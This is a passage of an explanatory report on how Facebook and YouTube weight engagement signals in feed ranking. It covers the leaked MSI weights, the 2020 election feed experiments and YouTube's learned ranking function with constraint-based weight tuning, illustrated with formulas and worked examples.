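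The producers are worse off, because each has put in effort that the other's effort cancelled out. Neither can stop alone without falling behind. They have only one first place to share however hard they work, so weights that discourage effort suit them best.

Suppose likes in this example are four times as hard to manipulate as clicks, with A = 4 for likes and 1 for clicks. With the weights that are best for the user, each producer spends about 1.3% of what first place is worth. If the platform put all the weight on likes, each would spend about 0.1%, but the user's chance of getting the better video first would fall from 81% to 69%.

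Likes save producers money partly because they are hard to manipulate and partly because they are noisy. When luck largely decides the ranking, effort is less likely to help. Effort can also be pointless when there is very little noise, because the better video is almost certain to win anyway. Producers may therefore do best with either very noisy or very precise signals, while the user always prefers precise ones.

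The claim that users need not worry about manipulation depends heavily on the model's simplifications, such as the assumption that manipulation is equally hard for both producers. If the maker of the worse video were better at writing misleading titles, the producers' efforts would no longer cancel out, and the user would also benefit from more weight on signals that are hard to manipulate.

The model also assumes that a producer's effort doesn't change a video's value. Milli, Pierson and Garg acknowledge that their result would not hold if effort made videos better, as it might if a creator tried to earn likes by explaining things more clearly. The model also leaves out any direct harm from manipulation. Two equally misleading thumbnails give neither video an advantage in the ranking, but a viewer who clicks on either one has still been misled, as YouTube's viewers were before 2012.

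### A test on Facebook links

To use these results, a platform has to measure the three properties. It can estimate faithfulness from surveys. If people like 8% of the videos they say they valued and 2% of those they didn't, the faithfulness of a like is 0.06. It can estimate variance by training the prediction model many times on different samples of its data and measuring how much its predictions vary. Strategy-robustness is the hardest to measure, because creators take time to find new tactics and share them. The best evidence may come from asking creators what they do.

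Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula for the user's best weights on a dataset of about 70 million links that people had shared on Facebook. The dataset records how many people viewed each link and how many chose each of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, which made some of them negative. The researchers used a statistical method that corrects for the noise.

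They had no survey answers, so they assumed that a "love" reaction meant that the user valued the link. They measured the faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They compared three sets of weights. One divided faithfulness by variance, one used faithfulness alone, and one copied Facebook's weights at the time, which counted each of the five reactions other than "like" as much as five likes. For the first two, they calculated weights from one month of data in 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. They ranked only links with at least 100,000 views in the month, which accounted for about 90% of all views.

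Dividing by variance produced the most value for users, as measured by the reactions. It put the most weight on "love" and "wow", while weighting by faithfulness alone emphasised "love" and "like". Its top links also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and more from websites that experts rated highly.

The gain over faithfulness alone is good evidence that noise matters in real data. Without noise, faithfulness alone would have performed best by definition, because the researchers used the same correlations to define value. The results on misinformation and website quality are useful because those measures do not depend on the assumption about "love". That assumption is doubtful for many links, since someone may value a report about a famine without wanting to react to it with a heart.

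Unlike a real feed, the test also ranked links in the same order for everybody. No user saw the results, so the test can't show whether people would have been more satisfied. Publishers posted all the links while Facebook was using its own weights, and might have posted different ones under another formula.

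## Facebook's weights for meaningful social interactions

Facebook set the main weights in its ranking formula by hand and kept them secret. They became public in 2021, after former employee Frances Haugen gave journalists internal documents, many of which Gizmodo later published. The documents include how many points Facebook gave a comment or an angry-face reaction, and years of argument among staff about how those points were affecting the News Feed, Facebook's personalised stream of posts.

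### EdgeRank

News Feed started in 2006, and at first staff ranked posts by "turning knobs", as Facebook executive Chris Cox put it. They turned photos up a little or another kind of post down, often after angry emails from users, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. Facebook then moved to a short formula called EdgeRank, which it was still using in about 2010:

priority = affinity × item weight × recency

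Affinity estimated how much a user wanted to hear from the person who had posted. Facebook calculated it with another hand-written formula, based on factors such as whether the two had interacted recently. The item weight depended on the kind of post, and photos counted for more than text. Recency fell as the post got older.

Suppose a user's sister posted a line of text yesterday. With an affinity of 0.9, an item weight of 1 and a recency of 0.5, her post scores 0.45. An acquaintance's new photo has an affinity of 0.3, an item weight of 2 and a recency of 1, so it scores 0.6 and ranks above it. The sister's post would rank higher if photos had a weight below 1.5.

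This calculation was easy to follow, but the item weights were crude. Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they were judgements about broad kinds of post, not about individual users. A machine-learning model can learn that one person responds to photos and another to links, or even that someone likes one friend's photos and another friend's links. Facebook also had far more posts to rank by 2013, when a typical user had about 1,500 that could appear on each visit. Lars Backstrom, who managed News Feed ranking, told MarTech that the model by then had as many as 100,000 weights, far more than any team could choose by hand. Facebook had stopped using the name EdgeRank about two and a half years earlier.

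The new system predicted how each user would respond to each post, including the chance that they would like it or hide it. This removed the need for a weight on photos, but staff still had to decide how much weight to give each kind of response.

### More interaction and less passive viewing

Fortune (2018) reports that in January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to stop concentrating on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that News Feed would predict which posts would start conversations between people and rank them higher.

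Zuckerberg gave well-being as his reason. He said research showed that people can benefit from using social media to connect with those they care about. Passively reading articles or watching videos, even entertaining or informative ones, "may not be as good", he wrote in a post quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2018). He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

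Time spent on Facebook had already fallen before the new ranking. Facebook (2018) reported with its annual results that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5% of the total. BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* dates the drop to the last three months of 2017. Spread over the 1.4 billion people who used Facebook each day, it comes to about two minutes each. Advertising revenue in that quarter was still 48% higher than a year earlier.

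Facebook was also responding to a decline in user activity, a motive it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares (posts that users pass on to their friends) had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report from the leaked documents that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline but "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content were partly to blame.

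More comments would therefore be good for the business and could also be a sign of closer friendships. But a comment consoling someone whose dog has died and a comment insulting a stranger both count as interactions, so the number of comments doesn't measure how meaningful they are.

### The formula and its weights

Narayanan pieced together the formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. In simplified form it is a weighted sum, adjusted for how close the user is to the person who posted:

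score = affinity × [w1·P(like) + w2·P(reaction) + w3·P(reshare) + w4·P(comment)]

A reaction here is an emoji, such as a heart or an angry face, that users can choose instead of a plain like. The probabilities are predictions, which Facebook (2021) describes in an engineering post. Staff chose the weights.

According to an internal note quoted by KEYT, Facebook staff had little more than a month to find a rigorous way to decide how much a like should count compared with a comment. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and searched the company's data, but also relied on trial and error and their own judgement.

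The 2018 points in the table below come from Hagey and Horwitz. The 2020 entries for reshares and comments come from Narayanan, and the 2020 reaction weight comes from The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

| Response | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, including angry | 5 | 1.5 |
| Reshare | 5, or 30 with added text | 1.5 |
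| Significant comment | 30 | far higher than the others |

Facebook also gave 30 points for a message and multiplied the points according to whether an interaction was between friends, members of a group or strangers. Narayanan presumes that Facebook valued reshares so highly to find posts that might go viral and spread them further.

Take two invented posts, a friend's wedding photo and a false claim about a politician. Suppose they are equally likely to attract comments, so that comments make no difference to the order, and that everyone who reshares them adds some text. With equal affinity, the other three terms give these scores:

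| Post | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(reshare) | Score with 2018 weights | Score with 2020 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| False claim | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The claim scores twice as high as the photo under the 2018 weights but about two-thirds as high under the 2020 weights. Under the 2018 weights, reshares supply 0.60 of the claim's 0.95 points, although just 2% of viewers would reshare it. The model therefore has to predict this rare response accurately. An estimate of 3% instead of 2% would add 0.30 points, which is more than likes and reactions together add to the scores of many posts.

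In 2018, the photo would have ranked first if its affinity multiplier had been a little more than twice the claim's. Narayanan thinks Facebook added affinity to favour friends and family even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement, since a model trained on engagement could have learned such preferences without a multiplier. But when a friend reshares a stranger's claim, the claim may benefit from the friend's affinity, so the multiplier is least effective against posts that spread through friends.

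### How publishers and parties responded

Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had helped the business. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

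That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its posts about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

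Political parties gave similar accounts. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. According to a leaked document quoted in *Choosing the Right Weights*, some European parties said the ranking had led them to take more extreme policy positions.

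BuzzFeed had an interest in blaming Facebook, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. The party's admission is more convincing because it is unflattering, but the 80% figure is its own team's estimate, and nobody reported how a similar party behaved without the change. These accounts are good evidence that people who posted for a living believed the new weights rewarded anger and adjusted their work accordingly, but weaker evidence of how much angrier Facebook became overall.

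Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent since the change, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But a 2017 report had already found that hyper-political publishers were especially good at provoking anger. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but the clashes over Catalan independence at the start of that period, in autumn 2017, could explain much of the rise.

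Facebook's own experiments are better evidence about the ranking. Its researchers had noticed that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, but this alone did not show that the formula was responsible. They then tested "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. When Facebook reduced this term for political and health posts, less false content spread. Because the test changed the ranking directly, it supports the claim that the term had helped false posts spread.

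### Cutting the weights

Facebook removed the downstream term for political and health posts in spring 2020, a year after a data scientist proposed limiting long chains of reshares. A team led by Anna Stepanov then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. Stepanov wrote that he was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Staff suspected that MSI itself was rewarding the wrong posts, so this condition would favour keeping the ranking as it was. For example, a change that stopped people from arguing under false stories would reduce comments and so look like a failure.

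Changing the downstream term only for certain subjects also required software that could recognise posts on those subjects. An undated internal Facebook proposal was to remove the term for all posts in countries at risk of violence, because the classifier for political posts missed many such posts in those countries.

Facebook gave emoji reactions a heavy weight because choosing one seemed to show a stronger emotional response, Nieman Lab reports. But Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, and each angry face then counted as a reason to show more similar posts. *Choosing the Right Weights* reports that Facebook found internal evidence that the heavy weight on angry reactions had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Staff proposed cutting the weight on emoji reactions in 2019, but Facebook dropped the idea at the last moment.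 One employee wrote that Facebook had chosen caution over trying to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on emoji reactions from 5 to 1.5 and also cut the weight on reshares to 1.5.

Narayanan suggests that these cuts may have backfired too, because the weight on comments remained high. Posts that provoke arguments get comments, and he quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said the channel deliberately posted divisive content to attract them. In the example above, the wedding photo leads the false claim by about 0.09 points under the 2020 weights if both are equally likely to attract comments. If the false claim is two percentage points more likely to attract one, any comment weight above about 4.7 puts the claim first again.

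Narayanan acknowledges that this is a conjecture. It depends on what people commented on, and he had no data on which posts gained reach after the cuts. Some evidence also suggests that any such effect would have been temporary. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Facebook for more than four years, writes that the company eventually stopped ranking political posts by predicted comments and reshares, and reduced the effect of both for all posts. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023), he says it did so after finding that such changes reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation and violent content. Other platforms may have done the same. In an interview, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray said that two other platforms at a private workshop had described making this change for political content.

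Facebook rejected the idea that its ranking had divided society. Spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before social media existed. Backstrom said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in an email quoted by Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions of the ranking before launch and had kept refining the formula. He said the goal of encouraging interactions between family and friends had not changed.

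A change in 2018 can't have caused divisions that were already growing, so Stone's answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address the staff memos' narrower claim that the weights gave divisive posts more reach than they would otherwise have had. Facebook's own tests support that claim, and the company acted on it. In August 2021 it expanded tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and Backstrom said the disadvantages of using engagement for such subjects outweighed the benefits. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since partly reversed this change. *Our Approach to Political Content* says Meta will treat political posts more like other posts.

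### Posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried to measure the harm posts did through surveys, instead of inferring it from comments and reshares. It asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to predict the answers for other posts. According to Narayanan, posts that reached more people were more likely to be bad for the world, so Facebook wanted to lower their scores.

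The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. The company could see the drop in visits immediately but had no comparable measure of the benefit to the world.

The drop in use might not have lasted, since Facebook's other penalties on low-quality posts reduced use at first but raised it over two years. Facebook would have had to accept lower use for a long time to find out.

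A small change in the strength of a penalty can greatly change how far a post spreads. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it to about a tenth because many chains of reshares ended early. Real networks will have different thresholds, but a slightly weaker penalty could plausibly lose most of its effect on viral posts.

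Facebook never defined what was good for the world. The survey let it leave that difficult judgment to users. Narayanan notes that traditional media make such decisions very differently. As with YouTube's surveys, people who believe a false claim may rate it highly.

### The 2020 election experiment

If ranking makes people angrier, an obvious remedy is to show the newest posts first. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics tested this with researchers from Meta during the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave a random group of them a reverse chronological feed, while the others kept the normal ranked feed.

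Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The academic lead authors had the final say over the papers' content.

The chronological feed reduced use by about 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. On both platforms, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil and hateful content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's ranked feed therefore showed people more uncivil content, as the memos about angry posts would suggest, but was better at limiting untrustworthy sources.

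The researchers found no significant differences in polarisation over issues, how warmly people felt towards the other party, or political knowledge.

A related experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Their political attitudes again did not change, but they knew less about the news. Guess explained that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. A low weight on reshares may therefore limit false stories but also leave users less informed, and adjusting the weight can't produce one effect without the other.

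#### The emergency measures

For part of the experiment, the ranked feed differed from Meta's normal one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election. These included measures to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, and the original paper did not report them.

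Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues reported.

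If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content without them would have been roughly 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22% less instead of 41% less. The real correction is probably smaller, since the measures covered only part of the experiment. But the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

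Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues think this caveat is not enough, because the system changed while the experiment was running. *Science*, which had published the paper, printed the criticism with an editorial on the importance of context. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that the editors wanted the caveat to be more prominent.

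The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the one about attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which cut people's exposure to such sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes. Most users saw little of this content and a few saw a great deal, so the average could hide a large effect on those few, as in the YouTube experiments.

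#### What a feed experiment can test

None of this tested the 2018 weights, because by September 2020 Facebook had already cut the weight on reshares and removed the downstream term for political posts. The chronological feed was also an odd alternative. Iyer and Schroeder note that it includes every post from every group and page a user follows, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly. They expect that a feed of friends' original posts, newest first, would have given very different results.

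They also doubt that surveys of political attitudes can detect such changes within three months, because people's views on important subjects are fairly stable and only one part of their lives had changed. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample had likewise found that big changes to ranking had no effect on general measures of well-being. It recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead.

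The experiment could not measure the effect the Polish party described either, because parties had no reason to change their posts for a few thousand users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also notes that ranking may influence attitudes indirectly by changing what people produce. To test for this effect, a platform would have to change the weights for a whole country or language and wait long enough for its parties and publishers to notice.

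## YouTube's learned ranking function

Like Facebook, YouTube still set its weights by hand in 2019. It has since started combining predictions with a small neural network called the Learned Ranking Function. Wu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) that YouTube launched the network first for the suggestions beside a playing video, then for the home page and Shorts.

### Why fixed weights drift

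Just before the switch, YouTube chose its weights by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that tries a few settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to pick the next settings. It needs far fewer trials than testing every combination, but it gets harder with each extra weight. Wu and colleagues explain that this made it difficult to add a signal, change a goal or use a more flexible formula.

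Fixed weights also go out of date when engineers improve the models that supply the predictions. YouTube's engineers often had to search for new weights after adding an input or changing a model's design.

A more accurate model can upset the balance between goals even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose the old model gives two videos a 4% and a 6% chance of a like, and the new one gives them 2% and 8%. The average is still 5%, but the gap has grown from two points to six. In a weighted sum, likes now contribute three times as much to the difference between the two videos' scores, even though the weight on likes hasn't changed.

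Predictions can become less reliable even when the model stays the same. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) describes an advertising system in which the typical gap between predicted probabilities and real outcomes was under 2 percentage points when the scores left the model. The gap was about 8 points at the auction for advertising space, after the stages in between had removed some of the candidates.

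For example, 100 videos might all have a predicted click rate of 10%, when half really get clicks 15% of the time and half 5%. The predictions are right on average. But if a filter removes the 15% videos as clickbait, every remaining prediction is twice the true rate.

### Putting a value on a whole list

A learned ranking rule needs a score to maximise, and YouTube's 2016 score did not count what people watched after the recommended video. Reinforcement learning can include later viewing in the reward. But a recommender shows a whole list at once, and there are about nine billion ways to choose and order five videos from a hundred candidates, which is far too many to try.

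Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, made the problem manageable with a method called SlateQ. (A slate is a list of recommendations.) They assumed that a viewer picks at most one video from a list, and that what happens next depends only on that video. The value of a list is then

value of list = Σ P(viewer picks video i from this list) × value of picking video i

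The value of picking a video is the engagement it produces plus the expected value of later visits, with more distant visits counting for less. Suppose a viewer is shown a list of two videos and has a 30% chance of picking a lecture worth 20 minutes of present and future viewing, and a 50% chance of picking a clip worth 8. The list is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 minutes. The program has to learn only one value for each video, instead of one for each of nine billion lists.

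In a small simulation with 1,140 possible lists, a program that learned a separate value for every list produced 2.2% more engagement than random recommendations. SlateQ produced 6.3% more and trained about six times as fast.

Ie and colleagues then tested SlateQ on YouTube's home page for three weeks. They replaced the predicted immediate engagement in the ranking score with SlateQ's long-term estimate and left the other terms alone. Sessions with SlateQ had significantly more engagement time than sessions with the existing system. This is good evidence that the method worked on a real service, though the test measured engagement, not satisfaction.

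The assumption that only the chosen video matters is a simplification. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that a thumbnail can make someone curious about a subject even if they don't click. The version of SlateQ they tested also did not account for how a video's position affects the chance of a click.

### How a viewer moves through a list

The Learned Ranking Function takes in the predictions of YouTube's large multitask model, such as the chance that a viewer will click on a video and how long they will watch after clicking. It also uses some details about the viewer and the video, including the video's topic. It has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny for a neural network, so it takes little compute to run.

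It uses a cascade model of browsing, in which the viewer looks at the videos one by one from the top. At each video they click, leave the list or move on to the next. If c is the chance of a click and a is the chance of leaving (abandoning the list), the chance of moving on is 1 − c − a. The probability that the viewer clicks on the video in position i is therefore

P(click at i) = (1 − c₁ − a₁) × … × (1 − cᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ₋₁) × cᵢ

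If every video has a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of making the viewer leave, 85% of viewers move on to the next video each time. About 72% reach the third video, and about 7.2% of all viewers click on it.

Someone who leaves the list may still come back to YouTube later through the home page or a search, so leaving has a value too. Wu and colleagues define the lift of a video as the future reward if the viewer clicks on it minus the future reward if they leave:

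lift = R(click) − R(leave)

value of list = R(leave) + Σ P(click at i) × liftᵢ

The best order comes from sorting the videos by

score = c / (c + a) × lift

The fraction is the share of viewers who click, out of all those who stop browsing at this video.

Comparing two neighbouring videos, A and B, shows why this order is best. Their contribution to the value of the list, among viewers who get that far, is

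A first: c_A · lift_A + (1 − c_A − a_A) · c_B · lift_B

B first: c_B · lift_B + (1 − c_B − a_B) · c_A · lift_A

Subtracting one from the other, A should come first if

(c_B + a_B) · c_A · lift_A > (c_A + a_A) · c_B · lift_B

Dividing both sides by (c_A + a_A)(c_B + a_B) leaves the score of A on the left and the score of B on the right. The swap doesn't affect videos further down, because the chance of getting past both A and B is the same in either order. Any list that isn't sorted by score can therefore be improved by swapping two neighbouring videos. This means YouTube can find the best list by giving each video one score and sorting, without comparing lists.

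Here are two invented videos with the same lift:

| Video | Chance of click | Chance of leaving | Lift | Click chance × lift | Cascade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruesome accident | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Cookery lesson | 0.08 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.48 | 4.8 |

The accident gets more clicks, so a score based on clicks and lift alone would put it first. But it drives a tenth of viewers away before they reach the lesson. The pair adds 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.48 = 0.98 to the value of the list with the accident first, and 0.48 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 1.02 with the lesson first.

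Subtracting the value of leaving can also change the order. Suppose a click on one video leads to a total reward of 5 and its fraction c / (c + a) is 0.8, while a click on another leads to 9 and its fraction is 0.4. Without the subtraction, they score 4.0 and 3.6, so the first video ranks higher. If leaving would have led to a reward of 4, the lifts are 1 and 5, the scores are 0.8 and 2.0, and the second video ranks higher.

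### What counts as a reward

The future reward after time t is a sum of everything that follows, with a discount γ between 0 and 1:

R = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

If γ is 0.9 and three successive watches are worth 5 each, the total is 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55.

The main reward, r, is "user satisfaction on watches". Wu and colleagues do not give a formula, but they compare it to a metric in an earlier version of *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). That metric combines people's engagement with a model's prediction of how they would answer a satisfaction survey, much as one might estimate valued watch time. That paper does not name its platform, where only about 2% of people respond to surveys.

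Even with a good prediction of satisfaction, someone has to decide how to use it. Christakopoulou and colleagues first rewarded a candidate generator with engagement multiplied by the predicted probability of satisfaction. This reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. They got better results by setting the reward to zero when the probability fell below a threshold, which they set at 0.75 after tests on recorded data. Ten minutes of viewing then gets a reward of 7.6 if the probability is 0.76, but zero if it is 0.74.

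With the threshold, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. That metric relies on predicted answers, so the real answers are a useful check. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%.

YouTube trains the Learned Ranking Function on viewers' activity from the past few days, so the "long-term" reward in the equation can cover a few days at most.

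### The training loop

YouTube trains the function on a small slice of its traffic, for example 1%. The current version ranks videos for those viewers, and YouTube records what they click and what they do afterwards. Training then adjusts the network in three steps:

1. On pages where the viewer left without clicking, it fits R(leave) to the reward that followed.
2. On pages where the viewer clicked, it fits the lift so that R(leave) + lift matches the reward that followed.
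3. On all pages, it fits the chances of clicking and leaving to the positions where viewers clicked.

The updated version ranks the next set of pages, and the cycle repeats. The system occasionally moves a randomly chosen candidate to the top of the list. Otherwise it would learn little about videos it already ranked low, and its mistakes about them could persist.

The lift may come from differences between viewers rather than from the click. Someone who clicks may have more free time than someone who leaves, and so would have watched more afterward whatever YouTube recommended. The network can account for such differences only as far as its inputs reflect them.

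### Holding the balance with constraints

YouTube has secondary goals as well as satisfaction, and the function learns a separate lift for each. It combines them in a weighted sum:

score = c / (c + a) × (lift₁ + w₂·lift₂ + … + wₘ·liftₘ)

The first version had fixed weights here, and Wu and colleagues found that the balance between goals was unstable. They therefore stopped fixing the weights and fixed a minimum result for each secondary goal instead. As part of training, the system looks for weights that solve this problem:

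minimise the average of (w₂·lift₂)² + … + (wₘ·liftₘ)²

subject to correlation(rᵢ, lift₁ + w₂·lift₂ + … + wₘ·liftₘ) ≥ αᵢ for each secondary goal i

Here rᵢ is the reward that a video earned on goal i, and αᵢ is the minimum correlation that staff require between this reward and the combined lift. The first line keeps the secondary terms small to disturb the main goal as little as possible. The system measures the correlations on the videos it moved to the top at random, since the other top videos were there only because an earlier version had ranked them highly.

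If a new model doubled every value of lift₂, a fixed weight would give the second goal twice as much influence, as happened with comments in the example of the lecture and the quarrel. Under the constraint, the best w₂ halves, so the order of the videos does not change.

In one example, a change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before YouTube introduced the constraints and by 1.46% afterwards. That is a large improvement, though Wu and colleagues chose the example and do not name the objective.

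The constraints preserve the balance between goals better when the models change than when people's behavior changes. If the second goal were likes, and creators learned to beg for them, a ranking could keep its required correlation with likes even as a like became a weaker sign that the viewer valued the video.

### Live results

YouTube tested the main parts of the function separately. The table shows how much better the version it kept did on long-term satisfaction across YouTube. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

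| Version YouTube kept | Alternative | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learned function | Old tuned formula | 0.21% | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Cascade model | Predicted click rate | 0.66% | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Subtracting the value of leaving | Treating that value as zero | 0.46% | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Learning the lift directly | Learning the values of clicking and leaving separately | 0.12% | 0.06 to 0.18 |

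Replacing the formula with the first learned function brought a modest gain that could have been close to zero. The cascade model brought a gain three times as large. That improvement came from people working out how a viewer moves down a list, after which the network learned the numbers.

When YouTube ignored the value of leaving, satisfaction from the suggestions beside a video rose by 0.2% (interval 0.14% to 0.26%), but satisfaction across the whole service fell. The suggestions were presumably taking viewing from the home page and search. A team that aimed only to improve its own list would have launched the worse version.

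### New weights on a schedule

YouTube has also used constraints with a simpler kind of formula. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe Automated Constraint Targeting, which starts with scores from a ranking model and adjusts them to protect secondary goals. In a simple version, the formula would be:

score = predicted satisfaction + w₁·(term for goal 1) + w₂·(term for goal 2)

Each secondary goal has a guardrail, a level below which it must not fall. The system looks for the smallest weights that satisfy all the guardrails:

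minimise w₁² + w₂² subject to S₁(w) ≥ ε₁ and S₂(w) ≥ ε₂

S₁(w) is the level of goal 1 when the weights are w, and ε₁ is its guardrail. If the satisfaction ranking already meets a goal's guardrail, that goal's weight is zero.

To estimate S without trying every set of weights on viewers, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions on a small fraction of pages and records the responses. For any proposed weights, the system finds the video in each pair that would score higher. It then averages the responses to those videos to get, for example, the share that viewers liked.

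Suppose the guardrail requires at least half the winners to come from new creators, and there are four pairs, each with one new and one established creator. The established creator's video leads by 0.5, 1 and 2 points in three pairs, and the new creator's video leads in the fourth. With no adjustment, new creators win a quarter of the pairs. If the system tries bonuses for new creators in steps of 0.1, it will choose 0.6, the smallest that wins them a second pair. If a new model then doubles all the gaps, 0.6 is too small, and the next search will raise the bonus to 1.1.

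YouTube repeats the search on a regular schedule, such as daily. It also runs a separate search for each experiment, because otherwise a new model might appear to improve satisfaction when it had only shifted the balance away from another goal. The system can search for several related weights together, but in production YouTube sets them one at a time to save computation. When Chang and colleagues reversed the order in which they set the weights for two goals, the weight for the first goal came out the same.

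In a live test, researchers changed a model in a way they knew would harm a secondary goal. The measure of that goal fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% (interval 2.18% to 2.32%) with Automated Constraint Targeting. The smaller drop was still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves this measure. The measure of a second goal shifted by 0.39% with a fixed weight and by 0.03% with the new method, which is indistinguishable from zero.

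The estimates from random pairs correlated at 0.82 with the real changes in 100 past A/B tests, so they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in those changes. They did much better than many of the tests on recorded data in earlier cases, probably because YouTube chose the pairs at random.

Staff can still read a formula like this, but its weights may change from day to day. The guardrails stay fixed, and they can be too rigid. If viewers really lose interest in a type of video, a guardrail on its share of recommendations will raise the weight so that the system keeps showing it to them.

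### A large model predicts and a small one chooses

By 2026 YouTube was using the same division of work for notifications as for its lists of videos. A large model predicts how someone will respond, and a smaller policy, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the predictions to decide what to show or whether to send a notification. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that separate predictions lose information before the policy receives them.

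They give an example in which a viewer has a 20% chance of clicking on a video and a 10% chance of saving it:

| | Save | No save | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| No click | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A conventional model gives the policy only the totals, 0.20 and 0.10. These fit many different tables, in which the chance of both a click and a save could be anything from 0 to 0.10. If the two were unrelated, it would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The true figure is 0.05, so people who click are more likely than others to save. The difference, 0.03, is the covariance:

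covariance = P(click and save) − P(click) × P(save)

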